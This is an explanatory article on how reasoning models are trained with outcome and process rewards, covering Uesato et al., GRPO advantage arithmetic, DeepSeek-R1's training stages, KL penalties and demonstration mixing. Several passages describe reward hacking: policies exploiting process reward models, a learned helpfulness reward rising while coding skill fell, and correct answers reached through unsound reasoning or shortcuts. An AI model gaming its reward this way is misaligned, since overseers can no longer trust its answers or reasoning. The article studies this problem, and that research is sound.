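# Combining process and outcome signals in training AI models to reason

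## Process and outcome signals, and the ways to join them

Reasoning models are language models that write out intermediate steps before they give an answer. Developers teach them to do this largely through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem many times, a scoring rule rates each attempt, and training makes the better-rated attempts more likely. An outcome signal is a rating based only on the final result, and a process signal is a rating based on the steps that led to it. Outcome signals are easy to produce when a program can check the result, as in arithmetic or code that comes with tests. Process signals take more work, because a person or another model has to assess the reasoning, and they are easier to get wrong. Many training schemes now use both but combine them in quite different ways.

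### A right answer with a wrong step

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which the two signals disagree. A man goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time, and the problem is to find how many masks he uses every two days. One of the paper's models answered in two steps. The first multiplied three outings by two masks to get six masks a day. The second stated that "there are 2 days in a day" and multiplied six by two to get twelve. The answer is correct but the second step is nonsense, so an outcome signal would count the solution as right, while a process signal would mark that step as wrong.

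The text of those two steps is the reasoning trace, also called the chain of thought. The model that wrote it is the policy. A language model writes one token (a word or part of one) at a time, and "policy" is the reinforcement learning term for the rule that gives each possible next token a probability. An answer check is a program that tests whether the final result is correct, and the mask solution passes it. An outcome reward based on that check is therefore the same for this solution as for one with flawless reasoning. A process reward depends on the steps or on the quality of the trace, so it could reward the first step and not the second.

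Human annotators can score the steps of a few thousand solutions. Beyond that, developers usually train a process reward model (PRM), which scores the steps, or the overall reasoning, of a solution. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in their survey, *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, that a PRM's score can estimate either whether a step is correct or how likely the solution is to reach the right answer from that step onward. The second step of the mask solution is false but leads straight to twelve, so it should score low for correctness and high for expected success.

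Both kinds of reward are open to reward hacking, in which the policy raises the measured reward without doing what the reward's designers wanted to encourage. An answer check pays for lucky guesses. A PRM is itself an imperfect model, and a policy trained against one may, as Liu and colleagues describe, produce long runs of correct but irrelevant steps. (The Chinese company DeepSeek gave reward hacking as its reason for avoiding learned reward models when it trained DeepSeek-R1 to reason.)

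### The 2022 comparison

Uesato and his co-authors, then at DeepMind, compared the two signals on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems with whole-number answers and human-written solutions. They used 7,118 problems for training and 1,319 for testing. To keep the comparison fair, they started every model from the same base model of 70 billion parameters.

Their process-based method was supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce the human-written solutions token by token. Their outcome-based method relied almost entirely on final answers. They put five worked examples in the prompt, sampled 96 solutions to each training problem, and fine-tuned the model on the solutions whose final answer was right. They ran five rounds of this loop, called expert iteration, which is a simple form of reinforcement learning. At test time, they sampled 96 solutions from each model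 and took the most common answer.

Uesato and colleagues then measured two error rates. Final-answer error is the share of test problems the model answered incorrectly. Trace error is the share of correctly answered problems in which human annotators found at least one wrong step in the model's solution. The annotators read 200 solutions with correct answers per model.

The two methods had similar final-answer error, 22.3% for imitation and 23.5% for outcome training, but outcome training needed only one to four tokens of human labelling per question, while imitation needed hundreds. Trace error, the share of solutions with correct final answers that contain reasoning mistakes, was 11.4% for imitation and 19.8% for outcome training. The outcome-trained model therefore reached the right answer through flawed reasoning on about 15 of every 100 test problems, compared with about 9 for imitation.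 Answer accuracy doesn't show this difference because it counts these solutions as successes, and a final-answer reward does not penalize their mistakes for the same reason.

The size of the gap is uncertain. The two trace error rates fall to 4.8% and 7.9% if an error counts only when both raters agree on it, and rise to 18.0% and 31.7% if one rater is enough, so their ranges overlap heavily. But the gap stayed in the same direction when the team added reward models. They trained a PRM on 1,560 solutions in which annotators had marked the first serious mistake. They also trained an outcome-supervised reward model (ORM), which scores every step but learns only from whether the final answer was right. They used these models to pick the best of the 96 samples at test time, and in some runs also to choose what the policy trained on.

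| Training | Choice among 96 samples | Final-answer error | Trace error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final-answer training only | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitation | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Imitation, then final-answer training | Majority vote | 20.2% | 12.1% |
| Final-answer training only | ORM | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitation | ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitation | PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Training against the ORM, no imitation | ORM | 13.8% | 5.5% |
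| Imitation, then training against the ORM | ORM | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Imitation, then training against the PRM | PRM | 12.9% | 3.8% |

The third row is an early example of combining the two signals. Adding answer-based training after imitation cut final-answer error by about two points, while trace error rose slightly, but not by a statistically significant amount. Another combination, imitation followed by training against a reward model, had the lowest error on both measures.

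Oddly, the reward model in that best run had learned only from outcomes. Its step scores agreed with human judgements of the steps 85% of the time, but with the outcome labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. The team guesses that recognising a correct step is easier for a model than working out the final answer. They warn against relying on this result in other domains. In school arithmetic, a wrong step usually makes the final answer wrong, so outcome labels carry a lot of information about the steps. They would carry much less where bad conduct improves the outcome, as when manipulating users raises their reported satisfaction.

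Four years later, far stronger models still sometimes reach right answers through unsound reasoning. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) examines 3,528 solutions by eleven models to contest and frontier-level problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. A panel of three language models flagged solutions that relied on guessing, numerical search or checking a few cases when the problem called for a derivation. Among answers that earned credit, GPT-4.1 had the highest flagged share, at 44.1%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the lowest, at 8.2%. The panel flagged shortcuts more often on harder problems, in 2.2% of solutions to easy textbook-level problems and 37.4% of those to Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult benchmark.

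Ren and colleagues call their figures lower bounds because the panel missed 39% of the shortcuts that human experts had confirmed. But the panel also flagged 17% of the solutions that experts had judged clean, so the figures could be too high for models that rarely take shortcuts. A shortcut also differs slightly from a trace error, because every step in it may be true even though the steps together don't establish the answer.

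A trace can also contribute nothing to the answer. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, trained small Qwen2.5 models with an outcome reward alone. They measured whether cutting the trace short changes the model's answer, and whether a separate model reaches the same answer from the trace alone as from the trace and question together. For the 3-billion-parameter model, the first measure fell on 19 of 40 tasks and the second on 17. On the tasks where both ended low, a model they trained to answer without a trace did about as well or better. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy climbed by more than 50 points. Outcome training seems to improve the trace when the model needs it to get the answer, and often to let it deteriorate otherwise.

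### How an outcome reward reaches the steps

The arithmetic of a common training method shows how a bad step survives. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper from DeepSeek, introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each problem the policy writes a group of G responses, and each response i receives a reward rᵢ. The method then computes an advantage for every response, which states how much better it did than the group's average:

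$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

DeepSeekMath took its rewards from a learned model. Work on reasoning often checks the answer instead. For example, *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) uses a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for any other.

Suppose the policy writes four responses to the mask problem. The first is flawless. The second contains the remark about two days in a day and still ends at twelve. The third correctly finds six masks a day, then adds two and answers eight. The fourth goes wrong from the start. The rewards are 1, 1, 0, 0. Their mean is 0.5 and their standard deviation is 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1, −1. (Software that divides by three instead of four when computing the standard deviation gives ±0.87, which changes nothing of substance.)

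GRPO with an outcome reward assigns a response's advantage to every token in it. The tokens of "there are 2 days in a day" receive +1, the same as the tokens of the perfect solution. The third response's correct first step receives −1 because of the later slip. Some of this averages out over many samples: the correct first step appears in three of the four responses, and its net advantage is positive. The nonsensical second step appears once, in a response that succeeded, so it receives no negative advantage in this group. Outcome training removes a bad step to the extent that the step leads to wrong answers, and the nonsensical step in the mask problem doesn't lead to any.

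The advantage then enters the quantity that training maximises. Each token t of response i contributes

$$\min\big(\rho_{i,t}\hat{A}_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat{A}_i\big)-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}$$

GRPO averages these contributions over the tokens of each response, and then over the G responses. The ratio ρ is the updated policy's probability for a token divided by the token's probability when it was sampled. A positive advantage pushes this ratio up, and a negative one pushes it down. Clipping removes the incentive to move the ratio further once it has shifted by more than ε in that direction. The last term is the KL penalty, which grows as the policy's token probabilities move away from those of a reference model, a copy of the policy that is fixed or occasionally updated. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 responses per question and set β to 0.04.

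A solution's advantage depends on the rewards of the whole group. Rewards of 1, 0, 0, 0 give the correct solution an advantage of about +1.73 and each incorrect one about −0.58, so training strongly reinforces a rare correct answer regardless of its reasoning. Rewards of 1, 1, 1, 1 give every solution an advantage of zero, even if one is far better argued than the rest. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) therefore keeps only groups with at least one correct and one incorrect response, though a process signal could still distinguish between four correct solutions.

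### Where a process signal can enter

Developers can bring information about the steps into this procedure at six places.

- The starting model: Yu and colleagues fine-tuned their model on a small set of high-quality traces before the outcome training, and both of their trace measures improved substantially.
- A constraint during training: the KL penalty in GRPO can hold the policy near a reference model that writes readable traces, while the outcome reward changes which answers it reaches.
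- A term in the reward: Yu and colleagues also tried adding their two trace measures to the outcome reward, which improved the traces and matched the accuracy of outcome-only training.
- The advantage: a method called VPPO, which Liu and colleagues describe, uses a PRM to find the first incorrect step, then rewards the sound part before it and penalises only the part that follows.
- The choice of training samples: PROF, from the same survey, keeps correct responses with high PRM scores and incorrect responses with low ones, and drops those where the two signals disagree.
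- The structure of the task: Wu and colleagues (2021), whom Uesato and colleagues cite, trained a model to summarise whole books by supervising the summary of each part separately, since judging full-book summaries would have cost too much.

Where the process signal enters training affects how much room there is for reward hacking. When a PRM's score is part of the reward or the advantage, training pushes the policy to raise that score, which it can do by exploiting the PRM's mistakes. Filtering samples by the score is less direct, but it still favours samples the PRM overrates. Demonstrations used to train the starting model give the policy no score to exploit, but they act only at the beginning, and the outcome training that follows can undo their effect.

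## Demonstrations before outcome training: DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that DeepSeek released in January 2025, is the best-documented large-scale case of demonstrations before outcome training. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes two models built on the same base. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with outcome and format rewards alone. R1 went through demonstrations, then outcome training, then a second round of each. The team tested R1 after every stage, so the results show roughly what the demonstrations improved and what they made worse.

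### R1-Zero

The base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token. To make R1-Zero, the team trained it with GRPO, without supervised fine-tuning first. They used a short template to instruct the model to put its reasoning inside one pair of tags and its answer inside another. Each training step used 32 questions with 16 responses to each. The reward gave equal weight to accuracy, which was checked by comparing the answer with a reference or running the code against tests, and to format, which meant using the tags. Neither part depended on the content of the reasoning.

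Over 10,400 steps, the model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a contest for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised it to 86.7%. Responses grew much longer, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as frequent. "Wait" was nearly absent early on and became common only after step 8,000. When the team doubled the length limit at step 8,200, accuracy and response length both jumped, so part of the improvement came from letting the model write longer responses.

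R1-Zero had probably seen worked reasoning before this training began. Guo and colleagues note that the web pages used for pre-training included many answers written by OpenAI's models, along with a lot of mathematics and code. The method also depended on the base model. Early attempts with models of 7 and 16 billion parameters failed to improve on AIME, and substantial gains came only at 32 billion and above. (A separate run on Qwen2-Math-7B, a small model specialised in mathematics, did reach 22.3%, compared with 7.9% for the instruction-tuned version of that model.)

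R1-Zero's traces were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. The model was also weak at writing and open-ended questions, since its training covered only tasks with checkable answers. More training of the same kind was unlikely to fix the traces, because a correct answer earned the same reward whether the trace used one language or two.

### From R1-Zero to R1

DeepSeek made R1's first demonstrations from R1-Zero's solutions. The team gathered thousands of varied reasoning problems, sampled several solutions to each, and kept those with a correct final answer and a readable format. They used software to check answers by comparing mathematical expressions, and simple rules to filter out text that repeated itself or mixed languages. Human annotators rewrote some reasoning traces in a natural, conversational style, and a language model rewrote more using these as examples. DeepSeek-V3,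 the company's general-purpose chat model, translated traces into the language of the question and expanded R1-Zero's bare final answers into short written solutions. Annotators then checked the model-written text.

The process signal in these demonstrations therefore mostly concerned how a trace reads. The filter tested the final answer, the rewriting changed the style, and Guo and colleagues don't describe anyone checking each step for correctness. A solution like the one with "2 days in a day" could pass unless an annotator happened to notice the mistake. The team says its motive was mainly product-driven, because users find reasoning more engaging in the first person, so R1 tends to write "I" where R1-Zero wrote "we" or avoided pronouns. The team also acknowledges that this style may lead users to trust the model more than they should. Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025) point out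 in *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* that the exact make-up of this dataset remains unknown.

Fine-tuning the base model on these few thousand examples produced a checkpoint called Dev1. The first reinforcement learning stage turned Dev1 into Dev2. This stage used the same rule-based rewards as R1-Zero, plus a reward for keeping to one language. It also used a weak KL penalty (coefficient 0.001) and replaced the reference model every 400 steps.

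The team then used Dev2 to generate more demonstrations. They sampled several solutions to each problem and kept only the correct ones, a procedure called rejection sampling. They also discarded traces with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code. Where a fixed rule couldn't check the answer, DeepSeek-V3 compared it with a reference answer. This gave about 600,000 reasoning examples, and the team added about 200,000 others on writing, factual questions, translation and similar tasks. Fine-tuning on the whole set produced Dev3. Marjanović and colleagues note that this round started from the base model, not from Dev2. Dev3 could therefore benefit from the first reinforcement stage only through the text Dev2 had written.

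The last stage was another 1,700 steps of reinforcement learning. DeepSeek kept rule-based rewards for reasoning problems and used learned reward models for helpfulness and safety on general requests. The helpfulness model scored only the final summary, to interfere less with the reasoning, while the safety model scored the full response. DeepSeek used these learned rewards only in the last 400 steps.

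### What each stage gained and lost

| Benchmark | R1-Zero | Dev1 | Dev2 | Dev3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024 (Chinese mathematics olympiad) | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 77.3 | 78.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (contest programming) | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 64.6 | 65.9 |
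| Aider-Polyglot (code editing) | 12.2 | 6.7 | 25.6 | 44.8 | 53.3 |
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| ArenaHard (general requests) | 53.6 | 77.0 | 73.2 | 75.6 | 92.3 |

The first demonstrations made the model much better at following instructions but much worse at mathematics. Compared with R1-Zero, Dev1 scored 25 points higher on IF-Eval, but 19 points lower on AIME and 30 lower on CNMO. Guo and colleagues attribute the drop in mathematics to the small dataset. Contest programming improved by more than seven points, so the model did not lose reasoning ability in general.

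The first reinforcement stage recovered 15 of the 19 points lost on AIME and barely changed instruction following. Dev2 still scored lower than R1-Zero in mathematics, possibly in part because it was trained less. R1-Zero took about 101,000 GPU hours, while R1's own training took 41,000, and R1's first reinforcement stage kept the shorter length limit throughout.

Dev3 reached 78.1% on AIME, higher than Dev2, although it was trained only by imitation. Filtered text could evidently pass most of what was learned in outcome training to a fresh copy of the base model. DeepSeek found the same with smaller models. It trained Qwen2.5-32B with reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps and got 47.0% on AIME. Fine-tuning the same base on R1's 800,000 examples, with no reinforcement learning, gave 72.6%. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) argues more broadly, from several domains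 and base models, that plain fine-tuning is competitive with reinforcement learning when the data are well designed. But DeepSeek's demonstrations existed only because outcome training had produced them, and R1-Zero alone took more than two-thirds of the project's GPU hours.

The final stage mainly improved responses to general requests, raising the ArenaHard score by almost 17 points and the AIME score by less than two. The finished R1 is far more usable than R1-Zero and better at code, but its advantage on AIME is less than one problem out of 30. It is still behind R1-Zero on CNMO and GPQA, by 9.3 and 4.3 points. These results support the view that demonstrations make traces more readable and broaden the model's abilities, but they don't show that demonstrations improve the best performance achievable on hard reasoning problems. The comparison also can't isolate the effect of demonstrations,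 because R1 and R1-Zero differ in data, rewards and amount of training as well.

### The language-consistency reward

Fine-tuning on single-language traces didn't keep later traces in one language, so DeepSeek added a reward for it:

$$R_{\text{language}} = \frac{\text{words of the trace in the target language}}{\text{all words of the trace}}$$

The team added this share directly to the total reward. It is a very simple process reward that depends only on the trace and needs no learned model to compute. The policy has little room to exploit it, because the obvious way to raise the share is to write in the target language. The reward does not measure whether the reasoning is sound.

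GRPO can make this reward matter more than its size suggests. Once a problem is easy enough that every answer is correct, a few words in the wrong language can lower a response's advantage as much as a wrong answer would. Suppose all four responses to a problem are correct, but one has a tenth of its words in the wrong language. The accuracy and language rewards add up to 2, 2, 2 and 1.9. GRPO divides each reward's difference from the group mean by the group's standard deviation, so the first three responses receive an advantage of +0.58 and the fourth receives −1.73. If all four were entirely in the right language but one answer was wrong, the rewards would be 2, 2, 2 and 1, and the advantages would be the same.

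DeepSeek measured the effect of the language consistency reward with an ablation, a comparison of training with and without one component. The team ran it on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small model that had learned from R1's demonstration data, rather than on R1 itself. Without the reward, language consistency declined steadily during training. With it, consistency stayed stable, mathematics scores were about the same, and coding scores fell slightly. In this model, outcome training without the reward partly undid the habit of keeping to one language that the demonstrations had taught.

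The loss of accuracy can be much larger when the model reasons poorly in the target language. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *R3S*, trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics problems in French, Portuguese, Japanese, Korean and Thai. With an accuracy reward alone, the model never reasoned in the language of the question, and it answered 63.0% of problems correctly. Adding a bonus of 0.1 for reasoning in that language raised consistency to 99.9% but cut accuracy to 55.6%. This task was harder than DeepSeek's, since R1's base model had seen mostly English and Chinese and only had to avoid mixing them. The full method in *R3S*, which also trains translation and gives the model hints, reached 63.7% accuracy with complete consistency. On two smaller models, its accuracy stayed below the accuracy-only result, by less than a point on one and by almost six on the other.

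### Why DeepSeek used no learned reward for reasoning

DeepSeek ruled out learned reward models for reasoning tasks, whether they scored outcomes or steps, because of reward hacking in large-scale reinforcement learning. Guo and colleagues add that retraining these models takes a lot of computing power and complicates the training pipeline.

DeepSeek tried PRMs early in the project and describes two further difficulties. Individual steps are hard to define in general reasoning, and it is hard to decide whether an intermediate step is correct, because automatic labelling may not be good enough and human labelling doesn't scale. DeepSeek found PRMs useful for ranking finished responses or guiding a search, but in large-scale training their benefits didn't justify the extra computation.

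DeepSeek publishes no measurements of its PRM experiments and says that these failures don't prove the approach can't work. Its published evidence of reward hacking comes from the helpfulness reward model. As training against that model continued, the reward rose while performance on Codeforces, a programming contest site, fell. DeepSeek therefore limited the learned rewards to the last 400 steps. The drop shows that a learned reward can damage reasoning, but not how quickly a good PRM would fail or whether using one in a more limited way would avoid the problem.

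DeepSeek relied on a language model as a judge when the model had a reference answer to compare with. Guo and colleagues consider this setup about as robust as a fixed rule for short, well-defined answers, but less suitable for long or open-ended ones. They object mainly to using models to judge quality without a reference.

### Whether demonstrations teach content or form

R1's first demonstrations were both correct and written in a readable style, so R1's results can't show whether the correctness or the style mattered. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, tested correctness and style separately in experiments on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For the numbers 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, one solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

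They trained two 3-billion-parameter models with the same reinforcement learning method for 250 steps each. Both started out poor at the game, but Qwen-2.5-3B reached about 60% accuracy and Llama-3.2-3B only about 30%. Qwen's traces already contained two useful habits, checking results and abandoning approaches that weren't working, while Llama's mostly didn't. The team also looked for two other habits, setting subgoals and working backwards from the target.

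The team then fine-tuned Llama on a small set of traces before reinforcement learning. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the traces to display chosen combinations of the four habits. With this preparation, Llama matched Qwen's results. It reached only about 30–35% when the traces were replaced with empty reasoning or with placeholder text of the same length, so length didn't explain the gain. Llama did just as well when fine-tuned only on traces that displayed the habits but ended in wrong answers as when fine-tuned on correct solutions.

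In this setting, demonstrations helped by teaching the model how to search, and reinforcement learning with an answer check then trained it for correctness. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that appears in successful attempts, so it can't strengthen backtracking in a model that never backtracks. In the runs that started with all four demonstrated habits, checking and backtracking became more frequent during reinforcement learning, while the other two declined.

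Countdown is a favourable case for this conclusion because it requires almost no knowledge beyond arithmetic. In organic chemistry, a wrong solution could teach false facts as well as good habits. The team also trained Llama further on 8.3 million tokens of general mathematical text, selected and rewritten to contain the four habits. Llama again came close to Qwen, while a matched set of text with few of the habits brought little improvement. But the test was still Countdown, and both models were small.

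"Form" also means something different in the Countdown work than in DeepSeek's pipeline. Gandhi and colleagues taught habits of search, which the model needed before outcome training could work. DeepSeek mainly taught a writing style, because R1-Zero had already developed long traces with checking and reflection through outcome training. That may explain why DeepSeek's first demonstrations lowered its mathematics scores while the Countdown demonstrations led to higher ones.

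### Whether a better fine-tuned model is a better starting point

Developers often choose the fine-tuned model with the highest test scores as the starting point for reinforcement learning. Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, tested this practice on hundreds of models with up to 12 billion parameters, using more than a million GPU hours. They fine-tuned each model on reasoning traces, then trained it with GRPO, and measured its accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks before and after GRPO.

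Scores after fine-tuning were a weak guide to results after reinforcement learning. For Llama3-8B, they explained 43% of the variation in the final results. One reason was that repeating the same traces could raise the scores without improving the final results. Mistral-NeMo-12B's fine-tuned scores kept rising through four passes over the data, but its results after reinforcement learning stopped improving after two. Fine-tuning raised Qwen3-4B's score well above the base model's, but more passes led to worse results after reinforcement learning. Training on short traces also raised scores faster than training on randomly chosen ones, probably because the short traces resembled what the model already wrote, but it led to lower final results.

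The final result was better predicted by the model's loss on reasoning traces it hadn't trained on, which rises when the model begins to memorise its training set, and by the share of problems it solves at least once in many attempts. The second measurement makes sense because, under GRPO, a group of answers that are all wrong doesn't improve the policy. A model that solves a problem once in a hundred attempts can still improve on it, even though its average score is almost the same as that of a model that never solves it.

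These findings are a reason not to judge the first stage by its own score. Judged by its AIME score, Dev1 would have looked like a failure, but it was the starting point for Dev2, which generated the demonstrations that brought Dev3 level with R1-Zero. The findings don't count against demonstrations themselves. In most of the team's experiments, two passes over half the examples worked better than one pass over all of them, both before and after reinforcement learning, so some repetition helps.

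### Mixing demonstrations into reinforcement learning

A developer can also use demonstrations during outcome training instead of before it. *Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposes LUFFY, a method that puts a demonstration into the GRPO group. For each problem, the policy writes seven responses, and the eighth is a correct solution written by DeepSeek-R1. An answer check scores all eight, and the group average includes the demonstration's score.

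This makes imitation strongest on problems where the policy fails. The experiments used GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation, so a response's advantage is its reward minus the group average. If all seven of the policy's own attempts are wrong, the average is 0.125 and the demonstration's advantage is 0.875. If four of the seven are right, its advantage is 0.375. If all seven are right, its advantage is zero, and the demonstration does not push the policy to imitate R1 on that problem. Ordinary GRPO would get no training signal from seven wrong attempts, but adding the demonstration provides one.

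The first version gave too much weight to tokens the policy already considered likely. GRPO's probability ratio divides the updated policy's probability for a token by that of the model that wrote it, which for the demonstration is R1. Yan and colleagues set R1's probability to 1, partly because the two models can split text into different tokens, so the weight is the policy's own probability. A token the policy considers 90% likely then gets 90 times the weight of one it considers 1% likely. As a result, the policy learned mostly the parts of the demonstration it was already likely to produce, and its responses lost their variety faster than in ordinary reinforcement learning.

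To correct this, the team replaced the ratio x with

$$f(x) = \frac{x}{x+\gamma}, \qquad \gamma = 0.1$$

The weight on a token of probability x then becomes γx/(x + γ)². With γ = 0.1, the weight is about 0.083 for the 1% token and 0.090 for the 90% token, so unfamiliar steps count almost as much as familiar ones. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) reproduced the method as a baseline, tried γ values of 0.01, 0.1 and 0.2, and also chose 0.1.

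Yan and colleagues trained mainly Qwen2.5-Math-7B, using 45,000 problems and R1 traces. LUFFY scored more than 6.4 points higher on average than earlier methods of reinforcement learning with answer checks across six mathematics benchmarks, and more than 6.2 points higher on three benchmarks outside mathematics. LUFFY also worked for training Llama-3.1-8B on hard problems, while ordinary reinforcement learning worked only after the team simplified the data.

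These gains show that R1's traces help, but not whether mixing them into reinforcement learning works better than imitating them first. Models trained with the earlier methods learned only from their own attempts, while LUFFY also learned from a much stronger model's traces. The fair comparison is with a model that imitates the same traces and then goes through reinforcement learning. Yan and colleagues report that other ways of using such traces did less well outside mathematics, which is some evidence for mixing. Six months later, Kang and colleagues still describe fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning as the industry standard, and say the stability and data needs of the combined methods remain open questions.

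A demonstration can also go into the prompt, where it guides the policy's attempts but isn't a target for imitation. When Qwen3-4B failed every attempt at a problem in Thai, for example, *R3S* gave it roughly the first 200 tokens of one of its own correct English solutions and let it try again in Thai. The new attempts were used for training only if at least one succeeded. *R3S* also filtered out problems the model couldn't already solve in English. With both the hints and the filter, accuracy across the five languages was 63.7%, compared with 60.3% after training on the same mix of tasks with neither, so the contribution of the hints alone is unclear. But because the hints came from the model itself, this gain, unlike LUFFY's, didn't depend on a stronger teacher.

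## Keeping the model close to a readable reference

Outcome training can undo part of what demonstrations taught a model. During that training, a KL penalty discourages the policy from moving away from the reference model. If the reference writes readable traces, the policy may learn to get more answers right while still writing much like the reference.

### A reward on every token

For a given prompt, the policy π writes a response y and receives a reward r(y). Training with a KL penalty maximises

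$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The divergence is the average of log π(y)/π_ref(y) over responses that the policy writes. A model's probability for a whole response is the product of its token probabilities, so this logarithm is a sum with one term per token:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[r(y)-\beta\sum_t\log\frac{\pi(y_t\mid y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid y_{<t})}\Big]$$

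Each token therefore carries a small reward of its own. Suppose the policy gives a token a probability of 50% and the reference gives it 5%. The logarithm of 10 is 2.3, so the token costs 0.092 at β = 0.04, the value in *DeepSeekMath*, and 0.0023 at R1's value of 0.001. A token that the policy considers less likely than the reference does earns a small bonus. None of this depends on the answer. The penalty is thus a process reward, but it measures how familiar the text is to the reference, and a familiar step can still be wrong. (PRIME, another training method, derives its step rewards from a similar ratio.)

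GRPO usually estimates the divergence with a slightly different term. *DeepSeek-R1* uses x − log x − 1, where x is the reference's probability divided by the policy's. This term is never negative, and it has the same average as the logarithm above because x averages 1 over the policy's own samples.

### The best policy under the penalty

The objective has an exact solution. Define a new distribution

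$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\big(r(y)/\beta\big)$$

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β log(π\*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z. Putting this in place of r(y) in the objective cancels the reference and leaves

$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The second is never positive, and it is zero only when the policy equals π\*. So the best policy is π\*, which multiplies the reference's probability for each response by exp(r/β) and rescales.

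Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and the reference solves a problem 5% of the time. At β = 0.5, the factor for a correct response is exp(2), or 7.39. The success rate becomes 0.05 × 7.39 divided by (0.05 × 7.39 + 0.95), which is 28%. Raising it further would increase the penalty more than the reward.

| β | Best success rate | Divergence (nats) | Cost in reward |
|---|---|---|---|
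| 0.5 | 28% | 0.28 | 0.14 |
| 0.2 | 89% | 2.31 | 0.46 |
| 0.1 | 99.9% | 2.99 | 0.30 |
| 0.04 | almost 100% | 3.00 | 0.12 |
| 0.001 | almost 100% | 3.00 | 0.003 |

The divergence levels off at 3.0 nats (the unit when logarithms are natural) because a policy that is always right only has to make each correct response 20 times as likely as it was, and the natural log of 20 is 3.0. At R1's coefficient, the penalty is then 0.003, compared with a reward of 1, so it barely hinders learning the right answers.

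In theory, the penalty still preserves the style of the trace. All correct responses earn the same reward, so the optimal policy multiplies their probabilities under the reference by the same factor. If the reference writes correct solutions in one language four times as often as correct solutions in two, so does the optimal policy. As the penalty coefficient β shrinks, the optimal policy approaches the distribution produced by sampling from the reference and discarding every wrong answer. With no penalty, every policy that always answers correctly gets the same score, including one that writes gibberish before the answer. With even a tiny positive β, the policy closest to the reference scores highest among them.

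The optimum preserves the reference's faults in the same way. In the mask problem, the solution with "2 days in a day" would keep its original share of the correct responses. A KL penalty can keep the policy's reasoning on a problem as good as the reference's, but it can't make it better.

### What a small penalty does in practice

Real training takes noisy steps based on a few samples per problem instead of computing the optimum. If a stray foreign word happens to appear in two successful responses, GRPO gives it an advantage of around +1 each time. When the word has reached ten times its probability under the reference, the penalty subtracts only 0.0023 at β = 0.001, which is more than 400 times smaller than the advantage. Over many samples, the effects of the word's chance appearances in successful and unsuccessful responses cancel out, and the weak penalty would eventually determine its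 frequency, but a training run may end or update its reference long before that.

GRPO's advantages are larger on problems that the policy solves very rarely or almost always, so the penalty is even weaker by comparison. On problems that the policy solves every time, the advantages are zero and only the penalty remains, pulling the policy towards the reference.

A small coefficient has more effect when the whole trace changes. An average divergence of 0.1 nats per token adds up to 1,000 nats over 10,000 tokens. At β = 0.001, that gives a penalty of 1, equal to the reward for a correct answer. R1's coefficient could therefore in principle discourage a complete change of style in very long traces, if the reference stayed fixed.

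### Moving the reference

DeepSeek replaced the reference with the current policy every 400 steps during R1-Zero's 10,400-step run. R1-Zero had the same settings as R1's first reinforcement learning stage, including a KL coefficient of 0.001. Clipping added little restraint, since *DeepSeek-R1* gives ε = 10 for R1's first stage, which let a sampled token become 11 times as likely before clipping took effect. The team found that lower values cut off learning from many tokens and hurt performance.

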